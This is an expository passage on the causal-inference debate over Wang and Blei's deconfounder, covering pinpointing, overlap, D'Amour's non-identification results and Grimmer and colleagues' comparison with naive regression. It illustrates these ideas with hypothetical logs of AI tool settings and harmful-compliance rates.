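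Wang and Blei's proof supposes that Z has a component Zs that relates only to A1. Given the rest of Z, the other causes carry no information about Zs, so A1 alone must determine Zs. They say this requires either that the rest of Z already determines Zs or that Zs determines A1, and a proper factor model allows neither.

This proof has a gap. If Zs is the sign of A1, then A1 determines Zs, but Zs doesn't determine the size of A1. Ogburn and colleagues raise a general version of this objection in a rejoinder, where Z includes some function of a single cause, though they admit the case is degenerate. Overlap would exclude this case, because knowing the sign rules out half the values of A1, but the proof doesn't use overlap.

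They also doubt that Z can be a confounder at all if the causes determine it exactly. An ordinary confounder still helps predict the outcome once the causes are known. For example, persistent users may extract more harmful answers than other users with identical settings. But if Z is a function of the settings, it adds no information to them. Wang and Blei accept this description and regard it as the basis of their method. They say a confounder is "effectively observed" when many causes together reveal it.

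In March 2020 the theory received a clearer statement. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, define a multi-cause separator as a variable that makes all the causes independent of one another, contains no more information than this takes, and leaves every cause some room to vary. They then make two assumptions:

1. Some multi-cause separator U, together with the recorded covariates X, gives joint ignorability: (A1, …, Am) ⊥ Y(a) | U, X.
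2. A single function of the causes, f(A1, …, Am), determines every multi-cause separator.

The proof is short. Every separator must equal f(A1, …, Am), so there is only one. Since some separator gives ignorability, this one does, and a well-fitting factor model recovers it.

Joint ignorability, which Imai and Jiang had suggested, replaces the original condition on each cause separately. Wang and Blei grant in a footnote that the counterexample with correlated causes satisfied the original condition, but they maintain that the published counterexamples violate pinpointing. In the counterexample with correlated causes, for instance, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when both causes are 0, so the causes do not determine Z.

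Pinpointing doesn't rule out the two-coin example, however, because the smallest variable that makes those causes independent is a constant, which is trivially a function of the causes. Joint ignorability does rule it out, but Wang and Blei say nobody can check that assumption. An analyst can't tell from this log whether it holds, because the world in which A1 and A2 affect the outcome produces the same log and satisfies both assumptions.

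In an April 2020 update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are sufficient for a factor model to control for confounding, and called the claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial", though not entirely trivial. That seems fair, since the theorem assumes that some separator gives ignorability and proves only that the factor model finds the same one. But they objected that the new assumptions undermine Wang and Blei's theorems about effects, which use the expected outcome at given causes a and a given value of Z. If Z is a function f of the causes, only the value f(a) can occur with a. Ogburn and colleagues compare using any other value to asking for the expected outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei had already acknowledged that a pinpointed Z violates overlap for the full set of causes, and that identifying effects requires further conditions.

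By this point the two sides agree on a good deal. Wang and Blei stand by the limits they had stated for the method, and they don't dispute that we can't learn anything about unobserved confounders from observational data alone. Ogburn and colleagues accept that factor models can remove confounding under extra assumptions, and they consider one of the original theorems largely correct, though its proof is faulty. That theorem covers a confounder that only sorts units into clusters and doesn't change the effects of the causes.

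They still disagree about why such methods succeed in genetics. Ogburn and colleagues think the methods work because ancestry leaves a common structure in every genetic variant and in the trait, so any large group of these variables reveals it. On this view, independence among the variants is a by-product of capturing ancestry. Wang and Blei think independence matters in its own right, because it defines which confounders the method targets and excludes mediators and colliders that several causes affect. On Ogburn and colleagues' account, which the coin example supports, an analyst of AI logs would need a reason to believe that whatever links the logged settings also accounts for the differences in harmful compliance, and a model's good fit to the settings doesn't provide one.

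### Three sources of correlation

In the examples so far, any correlations among causes came from a hidden common cause. Correlations can also arise because one cause acts on another, or because of how cases entered the log. Suppose a log of 3,200 requests records which of two tools were on and how often the answer did harm.

| Tools on | Requests | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and code runner | 1,000 | 9% |
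| Browser only | 600 | 5% |
| Code runner only | 600 | 5% |
| Neither | 1,000 | 1% |

At least three accounts fit these figures exactly.

- **A common cause.** Half the requests are risky. Each tool is on in 75% of risky requests and 25% of benign ones, independently within each group. The model complies harmfully with 10% of risky requests and no benign ones, and the tools have no effect.
- **One cause acting on another.** There is no hidden riskiness. Half the users open the browser at random, and doing so leads some of them to start the code runner, which is on in 62.5% of requests with the browser and 37.5% of those without it. Each tool adds 4 percentage points to a base rate of 1%.
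- **Selection of cases.** The tools are unrelated in the company's full traffic of 4,000 requests, with 1,000 for each combination. The company stores every request from its two standard packages, which include both tools or neither, and 60% of the rest. Each tool again adds 4 points to a base rate of 1%.

If a developer switched the browser on and left the code runner as it was, harm would not change under the common-cause account, and would rise by 4 points under the other two. (If the browser also prompts people to start the code runner, leaving them free to do so would add another point.)

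One factor model fits all three accounts perfectly. Its latent variable has two equally common values, and each tool is on with probability 75% at one value and 25% at the other. A predictive check compares the model with the logged causes, which are the same in every account, so its score is too. Treating the latent variable as a confounder that explains the harm would be right if riskiness were the common cause and wrong otherwise.

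Two on/off variables are easy to fit, but the problem doesn't disappear with more of them. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, studied a standard model for many on/off variables, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each variable has its own tendency to be on, and each pair has a strength with which the two agree or disagree. They proved that this model of variables acting on one another has the same distribution as a model with latent common causes, and as a model of independent variables in a sample selected on their common effects. The link to latent variables is an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used:

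exp(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2sθ − θ²) dθ

Here s is a weighted sum of the observed variables. The interactions come from s², which contains a product for every pair of variables. On the right, s appears only to the first power, so for any fixed θ there are no interactions and the variables are independent, as in a factor model with latent variable θ.

The equivalent factor model has one latent dimension for each non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix of interaction strengths, so it can be large when the causes interact in complicated ways. A one-dimensional factor model may then fail the check, which would be a useful hint. But the deconfounder has the analyst try another model after a failure, and Wang and Blei prove that every distribution of causes has a factor model that reproduces it. They offer this as reassurance that the search can succeed. It also means that passing the check is no evidence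 of a common cause. In their smoking study, both factor models passed even after Wang and Blei added a cause that was a noisy copy of another.

When causes act on one another, explaining their correlation can remove part of the effect under study. In the earlier example, safety training (A1) makes a model ask users for their reasons, which discourages some of them. Suppose the question also prompts others to attach a supporting document (A2). Training and attachments are then correlated because of the question, so the question is the variable that makes them independent. Adjusting for it removes the effect that training has through it. If users' persistence affects both whether the model asks and whether harm follows, holding the question fixed also creates a new correlation between training and persistence. Ogburn and colleagues use this structure to argue against Wang and Blei's claim that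 Z can't contain a mediator. Wang and Blei reply that the causes can't pinpoint such a variable.

Causes can also influence one another in film casts, one of Wang and Blei's applications. Imai and Jiang point out that casting Sean Connery as James Bond may influence who plays M. Wang and Blei think some links among causes are harmless, and give the example where A2 equals |A1| plus noise and the substitute confounder Z is |A1|. But once Z is fixed, A1 can only be Z or −Z, so the data support very few comparisons.

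The problems that selection causes depend on what determines which cases enter the log. In the example with 3,200 requests, selection depended only on the tools, so comparing harm rates within the log gives the right effects, and correcting for confounding could only make the estimates worse. If storage also depends on whether the answer did harm, those comparisons are biased, and a factor model of the tools lacks the information to correct the bias. Wang and Blei extend the deconfounder to selected samples on the conditions that the analyst knows how the causes are distributed without the selection and that selection depends only on the confounders. A company could meet the first condition by counting tool use across all its traffic. It would violate the second if it chose which requests to store based on the tools in use or the harm in the answer.

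## Whether the observed data then determine the causal effect

Suppose all of Wang and Blei's disputed assumptions hold. All the confounding comes from a hidden variable U that affects several causes, and the causes are independent of one another given U. Adjusting for U would then give the right effects. The analyst can't see U but has found the correct factor model, and so knows exactly how U relates to each cause. Even then, two different effects can fit the same log of unlimited size, in which case the effect is not identified. D'Amour (2019) gave two counterexamples of this kind in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* and proved that the problem is general unless the analyst also assumes something about how the outcome depends on U.

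### A linear example

His first counterexample is a linear model, simplified here. Each cause is U plus noise, and the outcome is a weighted sum of the causes and U, plus noise:

Aⱼ = U + εⱼ, for j = 1, …, m

Y = b₁A₁ + … + bₘAₘ + gU + ε

U and all the noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a log of conversations, U might be the riskiness of the request, the causes might be the length of the operator's instructions and the number of tools, and Y might be a score for how harmful the answer is. Raising cause j by one unit changes Y by bⱼ, and g is the direct effect of U on Y.

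A naive regression relates the outcome to all the causes at once and leaves U out. The causes still carry information about U, because the best prediction of U from them is

E[U | A₁, …, Aₘ] = (A₁ + … + Aₘ) / (1 + m)

Putting this prediction in place of U in the equation for Y gives

E[Y | A₁, …, Aₘ] = Σ { bⱼ + g/(1 + m) } Aⱼ

The regression coefficient on Aⱼ is therefore bⱼ + g/(1 + m), where g/(1 + m) is the confounding bias. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) proves the general formula for several confounders, each of which may affect the causes to different degrees.

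Suppose neither cause has any effect (b₁ = b₂ = 0) and g = 1. Regressing the outcome on both causes in the log then gives a coefficient of 1/3 on each. Among units with the same causes, the outcome has a variance of 4/3. This residual variance is the sum of the variance of the outcome's own noise, which is 1, and the variance of the part of U that the causes don't predict, which is 1/3. Because every variable is normal, any model that reproduces the distribution of the causes, the two coefficients and the residual variance reproduces the whole log.

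Write b and g for the values in some other model with the same log, and s² for the variance of the outcome's own noise in that model. They must satisfy

b + g/3 = 1/3

s² + g²/3 = 4/3

Here b is the effect of either cause, since both coefficients are 1/3. The two equations have three unknowns, so the analyst can choose g and solve for the others. The first equation gives b = (1 − g)/3. In the second, s² can't be negative, so g must lie between −2 and 2. Each effect can therefore lie anywhere from −1/3 to 1.

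| Model | Effect of U on the outcome (g) | Effect of each cause (b) | Variance of the outcome's own noise (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No confounding | 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Largest possible g | 2 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Smallest possible g | −2 | 1 | 0 |

All four models produce the same log. In one, longer instructions and more tools reduce harm, in two they increase it, and in the true one they have no effect. More conversations would only make the estimates of 1/3 and 4/3 more precise, and those values are the same in every row. The two extreme models are hard to believe, since they require riskiness to explain all the remaining variation in harm. Even if the analyst assumed that riskiness explains at most half of it, the range would still run from −0.14 to 0.80.

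D'Amour traces the ambiguity to the units of U. If U has half the spread but affects each cause twice as strongly, the causes have the same distribution. But if g is unchanged, U has half the influence on the outcome, and the effects of the causes must change to compensate. The example here fixes the variance of U at 1, which settles the units but leaves the same ambiguity in g. In his numerical illustration, the effects that fit the data include some with the wrong sign and some nearly twice the true size. He also constructs a sequence of models in which the range of effects that fit the data stays just as wide, relative to the true effects, however many causes there are.

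The factor model does help somewhat, because knowing how the confounder relates to the causes can make an otherwise unlimited range of possible effects finite. *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Zheng, D'Amour and Franks, 2021) shows this for cases where, given the causes, the outcome and the confounder depend on each other as they would in a joint normal distribution. In the example with two causes, the limit on g comes from knowing that the causes leave a third of U's variance unexplained. If the causes might predict U almost perfectly, the analyst couldn't rule out a huge g, because it would add little to the residual variance.

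Some comparisons also escape the problem. *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification* gives the rule for models like this one.

This 2021 paper shows that, for any two settings of the causes, the bias equals the confounder's effect on the outcome times the difference in the confounder's expected value between them. Raising A₁ by one unit and lowering A₂ by one leaves the expected value of U unchanged, so the log does identify the effect of that exchange, b₁ − b₂, which is 0 in every row of the table.

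### On/off causes and the general result

D'Amour's second counterexample uses on/off variables, for which three or more causes are enough to make the factor model unique. It also applies to the earlier log, in which 30% of requests are risky and each tool is on in 80% of risky requests and 10% of benign ones. Suppose the log also has a third tool, file upload, that follows the same pattern. Among requests with the browser and code runner on and file upload off, 86% are risky. Suppose also that 10% of requests with these settings end in harm, and an operator wants to know what the harm rate would be if every request had them.

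The log doesn't show which of these requests were risky. If all the harm came from the risky ones, their harm rate was 10/86, or 12%, and the rate among benign requests was zero. Since 30% of all traffic is risky, the overall rate would then be 3.5%. If all the harm came from the benign requests, their rate was 10/14, or 71%, and the overall rate would be 50%. Every overall rate in between also fits the log. The upper end is absurd if U really is riskiness, but the analyst has to know that from outside the log. Assuming that risky requests do at least as much harm as benign ones under these settings would cap the overall rate at 10%.

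The general result has the same structure. Among units with the same causes, the log gives the distribution of the outcome and the factor model gives the distribution of U, but neither gives the relation between the two. D'Amour writes the joint distribution as

P(U, A, Y) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(U | A) × c(Y, U | A)

The last factor, called a copula density, describes how Y and U vary together among units with the same causes. Setting c = 1 always fits the log, and it means that Y and U are unrelated among such units and the causal effects can be read directly from the log. If there is confounding, the true c fits equally well but gives a different answer. His theorem is therefore that, without parametric restrictions on the outcome model, either P(Y(a)) equals P(Y | A = a) or the log doesn't identify P(Y(a)). Even if the first possibility holds, an analyst can't tell that from the log, as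 in the two-coin example.

Software will still return a number. D'Amour drew 15,000 data points from a model with six on/off causes. He estimated the outcome rate under one setting by maximum likelihood, with a weak penalty that favoured a particular relation between Y and U. He could move the estimate to any point in the range by changing which relation the penalty favoured.

### Pinpointing against overlap

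The range can grow as the causes reveal more about U, as it does in the example with three tools. When all three are on, 99.5% of requests are risky. Suppose that 10% of the requests with all three on end in harm. The log contains so few benign requests with these settings that their harm rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Because benign requests make up 70% of the traffic, the overall harm rate if every request had all three tools on could be anywhere from 3% to 73%.

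When the causes determine U completely, there is no c left to specify, but overlap fails because units with different values of U never share a combination of causes. D'Amour writes in his comment on the deconfounder that the same causes cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments under study. If they measure the confounder with error, the data do not determine its relation to the outcome, and if they measure it perfectly, the analyst never sees what a given combination does to units with another value of U. Wang and Blei, who had conceded the loss of overlap, also note that when the causes do not pinpoint the substitute confounder, some uncertainty about it remains even with infinite data.

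Their 2019 paper also says that many factor models satisfy overlap. In probabilistic PCA, for instance, the causes have a normal distribution given Z, so every value is possible. Overlap therefore holds for the latent Z in the model, but the analyst adjusts for the estimate ẑ. Imai and Jiang point out that ẑ is a function of the causes, so it has only one possible value for each combination of them. As the number of units grows, ẑ converges to a function of the causes rather than to the true confounder, which is random even given the causes.

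In a linear model with a linear ẑ, the failure of overlap takes the form of exact collinearity, where one variable in a regression is a weighted sum of the others. With two causes, ẑ = (A₁ + A₂)/3. The regression of the outcome on A₁, A₂ and ẑ has coefficients β, β and γ, and its predictions match the log whenever

β + γ/3 = 1/3

Raising γ by 3 and lowering each β by 1 changes no prediction, so least squares has no unique solution. Wang and Blei avoid this problem in their experiments by putting normal priors on the coefficients, which Grimmer and colleagues analyse as a ridge penalty. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the error that the regression minimises. Even a penalty too weak to affect the fit selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

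The solution it picks depends on the units of ẑ. With ẑ as defined above, each estimated effect is 0.27. Rescaling ẑ to have variance 1 changes the estimate to 0.25. If the analyst instead multiplies ẑ by ten, a small γ is enough to account for the outcome, and the estimate falls to 0.01. This is close to the true effect in this example, but the log could equally have come from the model without confounding, where the true effect is 1/3.

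Wang and Blei suggest that an analyst could detect the problem from the posterior distribution, because with non-informative priors it spreads over all the values that fit the data. Normal priors are informative, and along the direction that the data do not constrain, the posterior only reflects the prior.

### Effects of all the causes: Theorem 6

Three theorems in Wang and Blei's 2019 paper add conditions to avoid the conflict with overlap. All three assume consistency, no interference, single ignorability and pinpointing.

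Theorem 6 covers the average effect of changing all the causes from one setting, a, to another, a′. It adds two conditions. The substitute must be a piecewise constant function of the causes, so that small changes in continuous causes almost never alter ẑ. The outcome must also be separable, which, leaving out recorded covariates, means

E[Y(a) | Z = z] = f₁(a) + f₂(z)

The observed outcomes must split in the same way, and the functions must be smooth.

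Suppose ẑ sorts conversations into two groups, according to whether a weighted total of many continuous settings exceeds a threshold. Within each group, the harm score rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of instruction length, and at the threshold it jumps by 3. Because ẑ is constant within each group, the confounder can't be responsible for the slope of 0.2. Under separability, the analyst can then apply that slope to a change that crosses the threshold, and attribute the jump to the confounder.

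The first condition excludes many common factor models. In probabilistic PCA, ẑ changes smoothly with the causes, so Theorem 6 doesn't apply. A mixture model, which assigns each unit to a cluster, is a more natural candidate, but the Gaussian mixture did badly on the predictive checks described earlier. For on/off causes, Wang and Blei use a similar condition instead. If the change switches on a single tool, switching it on must leave ẑ unchanged for at least one combination of the other settings.

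Separability means the confounder doesn't alter the effects of the causes. That may hold when the causes are genetic variants and the confounder is ancestry, but it is less plausible for safety training, whose effect in the two-checkpoint example was twenty times as large on risky requests as on benign ones. Wang and Blei allow for confounders that interact with the causes if the analyst has recorded them, so the log would have to include the riskiness of each request.

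An analyst can't fully check separability against the log either. Data near the threshold might show that the size of the jump varies, which would be evidence against separability, but no data show how settings from one group would affect conversations from the other. D'Amour therefore classes Theorem 6 as identification by parametric assumption and calls the strategy risky, because the model must fit the outcomes in the log and also be true of outcomes that nobody observes. As the sample grows, the estimated uncertainty from such a model shrinks around one value, even though other models fit equally well and lead to different values.

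Imai and Jiang make a related criticism. Since ẑ is a function h of the causes, the separable model for the observed outcomes is really

E[Y | A] = f₃(A) + f₄(h(A))

and its validity depends on which factor model supplied h. So does the requirement that ẑ be piecewise constant. An analyst who changes the factor model also changes what the theorem assumes about the outcome.

Pinpointing is hard to satisfy even when separability holds. Grimmer and colleagues prove that if finitely many causes come from a factor model with a continuous density, the deconfounder doesn't converge to the true causal effect under any outcome model with separable confounding. The causes contain noise, so ẑ always misses part of the confounder, which biases the estimates.

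### Effects of some of the causes: Theorem 7

Theorem 7 identifies the average effect of changing the first k causes while the others keep the distribution they have in the log. It does not identify the effect of changing every cause at once. Separability is no longer necessary, but the first k causes must satisfy overlap given ẑ and the recorded covariates. Of these results, Theorem 7 is the closest to what a developer wants from a log, since the checkpoint could be the one cause under study and the other settings could be used to infer the confounder. Overlap would then require both checkpoints to appear at every value of ẑ.

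Pinpointing rules out overlap for the full set of causes but not for a subset. Wang and Blei give the example of a ẑ that is a weighted sum of all m causes, where any m − 1 of them can still vary when ẑ is fixed. But the last cause must then change to compensate, which makes the causes dependent given ẑ and contradicts the factor model. D'Amour notes that the theorem's overlap condition in fact implies that ẑ depends only on the causes outside the subset. If the subset is the checkpoint, the other settings alone must determine the confounder exactly.

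Ignoring this requirement can reverse the sign of an estimate. In the linear model with three causes, suppose the effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the analyst regresses the outcome on A₁ and ẑ only. With ẑ fixed, raising A₁ by one unit means lowering the other two by one unit in total. The coefficient on A₁ is therefore 0.1 minus the average of the other two effects, or −0.3. Grimmer and colleagues show that this kind of bias can persist no matter how many causes there are. In this symmetric model, the bias disappears if the effects of the other causes average zero. A geneticist might defend that assumption for thousands of variants with small effects in both directions, but it is harder to defend for a log with a dozen settings, most of them chosen because they make the system more capable.

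If the other causes do determine the confounder, the analyst can adjust for them directly:

E[Y(a₁, …, aₖ)] = E{ E[Y | a₁, …, aₖ, Aₖ₊₁, …, Aₘ] }

D'Amour derives this formula from the theorem, and it contains no factor model. He thinks the factor model is more interesting as a test of whether the remaining causes capture the confounding, if the analyst can assume the right causal structure. Ogburn and colleagues reject Theorem 7 altogether, because its proof infers ignorability from the fact that a factor model fits, and they dispute that step.

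### Changes that leave the substitute alone: Theorem 8

Theorem 8 requires neither overlap nor separability. It concerns units that have the causes a in the log, and identifies what their average outcome would have been under a′, provided that both settings lead to the same ẑ. In D'Amour's simplified form,

E[Y(a′) | A = a] = E[Y | A = a′], if ẑ(a) = ẑ(a′)

Since the confounder is the same in both groups, the analyst can use one group's outcomes to predict the other's. In Wang and Blei's example, the substitute captures a film's genre. The analyst can estimate what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the *Bourne* trilogy, since both are spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*.

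The condition is easy to check for a given ẑ, and the theorem is the most conservative of the three, but it excludes many of the comparisons people want. In the linear model with two causes, it covers exchanging A₁ for A₂, an effect that can be identified from the log anyway, but not raising either cause on its own. In a log of AI systems, it covers comparing two checkpoints only at settings where changing the checkpoint doesn't change ẑ. If a router sends risky requests to the trained checkpoint, then in a factor model that includes the checkpoint among its causes, the checkpoint will normally be evidence of riskiness. The estimate ẑ then changes with the checkpoint, so the theorem doesn't apply, unless the other settings already determine ẑ.

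Wang and Blei say that their theorems don't contradict D'Amour's result, because his concerns the average outcome E[Y(a)] under a fixed setting, while theirs concern other quantities and add assumptions. They are right, but changing the quantity alone wouldn't be enough, because in the linear example the log doesn't determine the effect of one extra unit of a cause either.

Imai and Jiang conclude that nonparametric identification is "generally difficult to obtain" with the deconfounder. They think the added restrictions may severely limit its use, and that even an analyst who meets these restrictions may learn the effects only for a restricted range of settings. They think parametric models or additional variables such as instruments could help. In a parametric model, the coefficient of ẑ can be separated from those of the causes if ẑ isn't linear in the causes. But they cite a warning from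 the statisticians David Cox and Christl Donnelly that if a question can't be settled nonparametrically, it is usually dangerous to settle it parametrically.

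## Whether the deconfounder improves on ordinary regression

An analyst with a log of many causes could skip the factor model and simply regress the outcome on all the causes. Wang and Blei use this naive regression as the baseline that the deconfounder should beat. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023), in *Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, prove that when the deconfounder's assumptions hold, a flexible enough naive regression also approaches the right answer as the number of causes grows. They also repeat the earlier studies of the deconfounder and find that neither method consistently does better.

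### How the bias depends on the number of causes

In the linear example of the last section, the naive coefficient on each of m causes has a bias of g/(1 + m), where g is the effect of the hidden confounder U on the outcome. With g = 1, the bias is 0.33 for two causes, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. With a hundred causes, any 99 of them predict U almost perfectly, so the coefficient on the remaining one mostly reflects variation unrelated to U.

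This formula assumes that U affects every cause equally. If one unit of U raises cause j by θⱼ instead, the bias in its coefficient is

gθⱼ / (1 + θ₁² + … + θₘ²)

The bias vanishes only if the sum of squares grows without limit as causes are added. Grimmer and colleagues call this condition strong infinite confounding, and they prove that pinpointing requires it in the linear model. Adding more fields to a log won't necessarily satisfy it. Suppose users' persistence affects only five settings, each with θⱼ = 1. The bias for each is then 1/6, or 0.17, whether the log has five settings or five hundred. The condition can also fail when a confounder affects infinitely many causes. If θⱼ = 1/j², the sum never exceeds 1.09, and the bias for the first cause falls only from 0.50 with one cause to 0.48 with infinitely many.

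So the theory has to exclude confounders that affect any fixed number of causes, not only those that affect a single cause.

Even when U affects every cause equally, the benefit of having many causes depends on whether we want the effect of raising one cause by one unit or of raising all of them by one unit each. For both effects, the table gives the bias of naive regression and the range of values that fit an unlimited log, in the earlier case where g = 1 and no cause has any effect.

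| Number of causes | Bias, one cause | Possible effects, one cause | Bias, all causes | Possible effects, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 to 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 to 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.22 to 0.41 | 0.91 | −2.2 to 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.99 | −9 to 11 |

The errors in the coefficients are small but have the same sign, so when all the causes change together, the errors add up to m/(1 + m), which approaches 1 as m grows. In the log, a rise in every cause at once looks like a rise in U, and the resemblance grows with the number of causes. The range of possible joint effects also widens, and with 100 causes it runs from −9 to 11, although the outcome has a standard deviation of only 1.4.

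The ends of that range are implausible. At the lower end, g is about 10, and the causes happen to cancel nearly all of it. But if the analyst could somehow establish that g lies between 0 and 2, the effect of raising one cause would lie between −0.01 and 0.01, while the effect of raising all 100 could still be anywhere from −0.99 to 0.99.

Having many causes therefore helps in estimating the effect of one cause, or a few, when the confounder affects a great many others. An operator might learn the effect of enabling one tool this way, but not the effect of a new configuration that changes every setting. Even for a single cause, a bias of 0.01 matters when the true effect is small. If each of a hundred settings has a true effect of about 0.01, the bias is as large as the effect being estimated.

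### What the variants of the deconfounder add

Because the substitute confounder ẑ is a function of the causes, it adds no information to the naive regression. Grimmer and colleagues analyse three ways around the resulting collinearity between ẑ and the causes in a linear model.

One option is to penalise large coefficients, as Wang and Blei do with their normal priors. In the linear example with equal effects and ẑ scaled to have variance 1, a weak ridge penalty multiplies each naive coefficient by (m + 1)/(m + 2). With two causes and no true effect, the estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.25, which is an improvement. If each true effect were −1, naive regression would give −0.67 and the penalised deconfounder −0.50, which is further from the truth. The penalty shrinks estimates towards zero, so it helps here only if confounding has pushed them away from zero. An analyst who doesn't know the true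 effects can't tell whether it has. Under strong infinite confounding, both the penalty's distortion and the confounding bias disappear.

Another way to avoid collinearity with the causes is to average the regression over random draws of Z. In the linear model, however, this has exactly the same bias as naive regression for any number of causes. Adding a fixed amount of random noise to ẑ is worse, because the bias remains even with infinitely many causes.

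The subset deconfounder regresses the outcome on ẑ and only the causes of interest. Geneticists often do something similar when they test one variant at a time. Strong infinite confounding doesn't remove the bias from leaving out the other causes, so the method needs a further condition. One such condition is that the confounder doesn't affect the cause of interest. Another is that the effects of the omitted causes average out to zero and are unrelated to how strongly the confounder affects each of them. These are assumptions about effects that the analyst is trying to learn.

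In a simulation where every cause had an effect of 10, the subset deconfounder estimated each effect as roughly zero, so its typical error was 10.0 with both three causes and 200. The error of naive regression fell from 0.333 to 0.011 over the same range, close to the 0.010 of a regression that included the true confounder. When the effects shrank towards zero as causes were added, the subset deconfounder's error also fell, from 0.611 to 0.033.

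Their main theorem extends the comparison to non-linear factor models. It assumes that the causes have a continuous distribution, that they pinpoint Z, that adjusting for Z removes the confounding, and that the effects are the same for every unit. Under these assumptions, if any version of the deconfounder converges to the true effect of a cause, so does a naive regression that includes an unrestricted function of the other causes. They acknowledge that fitting such a function takes a lot of data. They suggest that a correctly specified factor model might need less, but said in their 2020 draft that nobody had yet shown this in a simulation.

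### Repeating the earlier simulations

Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and tutorials, but changed some of the fitting methods to make them more stable and tried other parameter values. They attribute most of the difference between their conclusions and the original ones to these two changes.

One design comes from *The Medical Deconfounder* (2019), which applied the method to health records. The design has 1,000 patients, two treatments and a hidden confounder, and only the second treatment has an effect, of 0.3. The paper reported results from one simulated dataset, while Grimmer and colleagues generated 1,000. They tried the original fitting method and a simpler one, which takes the first principal component as ẑ and uses ridge regression. They then changed the first treatment's effect from 0 to −0.3. Each cell gives the root mean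 squared errors for the first and second treatments.

| Method | First effect is 0 | First effect is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder observed | 0.032, 0.033 | the same |
| Naive regression | 0.125, 0.164 | the same |
| Deconfounder, original fitting method | 0.690, 0.897 | 0.701, 0.914 |
| Deconfounder, ridge regression | 0.031, 0.149 | 0.191, 0.106 |

With the original fitting method, near-collinearity makes the estimates vary widely across datasets. The ridge version looks very accurate for the first treatment when its true effect is zero, because the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero. When that effect is changed to a nonzero value, the ridge version does worse than naive regression on the first treatment and better on the second.

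A design from Wang's online tutorial is more favourable to the deconfounder. The outcome depends on the squares of two causes and of the confounder. Adding the square of ẑ to a regression on the squares of the causes helps because it contains the product of the two causes, which that regression leaves out. But an analyst who knows the model well enough to use the square of ẑ could work out the right combination of the causes directly. When Grimmer and colleagues did this, they matched the deconfounder if the variables were positively correlated and beat it if they were negatively correlated.

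In the genetic simulations, they found that the deconfounder did worse than naive regression on the variants that had real effects, which are the ones geneticists look for. They also write that Wang and Blei's own results for these simulations show an improvement of at most 3%. But in the strong-signal results in Wang and Blei's preprint, the best factor model reduced the error by 17%, so the 3% may refer to only some of the simulations.

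In another simulation, the factor model's predictive check did not reliably indicate whether the deconfounder would be accurate or whether it would beat naive regression. For the subset deconfounder, the check can't indicate either one even in principle, because the bias depends on how the omitted causes affect the outcome, and the check never uses the outcome.

### Stan Lee's cameos

Grimmer and colleagues re-analyzed the film study, which uses real data. They used the same films and actors, and the Poisson factor model with 50 latent dimensions that Wang and Blei had saved. The table gives the three largest estimates from several regressions. Each estimate is the factor by which an actor's presence multiplies a film's revenue.

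| Regression | Largest estimated multipliers |
|---|---|
| Naive | Stan Lee 9.31, John Ratzenberger 9.26, Sacha Baron Cohen 7.09 |
| Deconfounder, saved factor model | Stan Lee 9.29, John Ratzenberger 8.29, Sacha Baron Cohen 8.12 |
| Deconfounder, refitted factor model | Courteney Cox 15.32, Tom Cruise 14.74, John Ratzenberger 11.13 |
| Naive, adjusted for budget | Sacha Baron Cohen 6.93, Brian Doyle Murray 4.08, Conrad Vernon 4.04 |

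Stan Lee wrote comics for Marvel and made brief cameos in the films based on them, about 200 seconds in all. If the estimates are read as causal effects, these cameos earned $15.5 billion, most of the revenue of the Marvel films. The deconfounder changed the naive estimate by less than 1%, although belonging to a series with enormous budgets is the sort of confounder it is supposed to capture. Refitting the same kind of factor model also produced a very different ranking of actors, which is worrying because the results depend on which fit the analyst uses.

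Adjusting for budget brought most of the estimates down to a more believable size, though they were probably still too high. Budget is an imperfect variable to adjust for because it includes stars' fees, so holding it fixed may remove some of a star's real effect, though this hardly matters for a cameo.

Film casting can break the deconfounder's assumptions in two ways. Casting one actor can influence who else is cast, and producers who keep hiring the same few people create confounders that affect only a few causes. A defender of the method could therefore say that films were a poor choice of application, but Wang and Blei chose them as their main case study and argued that adjusting for recorded covariates was unnecessary.

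Wang and Blei appear not to have published a direct reply. After Grimmer and colleagues sent them a draft in July 2020, a version of the film code that adjusts for budget and running time appeared online. In *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding*, Wang and Blei (2021) listed the draft among the contributions to the debate and gave the deconfounder a different justification. It assumes that some function of the causes has no effect on the outcome, rather than that the causes determine the substitute confounder, and it covers the effects of some of the causes but not of all of them together. This avoids the objection that pinpointing needs infinitely many causes, but doesn't address the film estimates.

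### Errors in recovering the latent variable

Adams and Hansen (2025), in *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, largely accept the criticism and set the method a more modest task. They separate the statistical problem from the causal one by defining their target without any causal terms:

E{ E[Y | Aⱼ = a, all the other causes] }

This is the average outcome at a given value of one cause, adjusted for all the others. It equals a causal effect only if adjusting for the other causes removes the confounding, and the analyst has to argue separately that it does.

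Adams and Hansen imagine an infinite list of causes, of which the log contains the first m. The causes must be independent given Z, and the analyst must be able to work out Z from the infinite list even after removing any one cause. The second requirement ensures that Z contains nothing that relates to only one cause. Wang and Blei's proof was weak on this point. Adjusting for Z then gives the same result as adjusting for all the other causes. With a finite log, the analyst recovers Z only approximately, and they work out how much this matters when Z sorts units into a finite number of classes, K.

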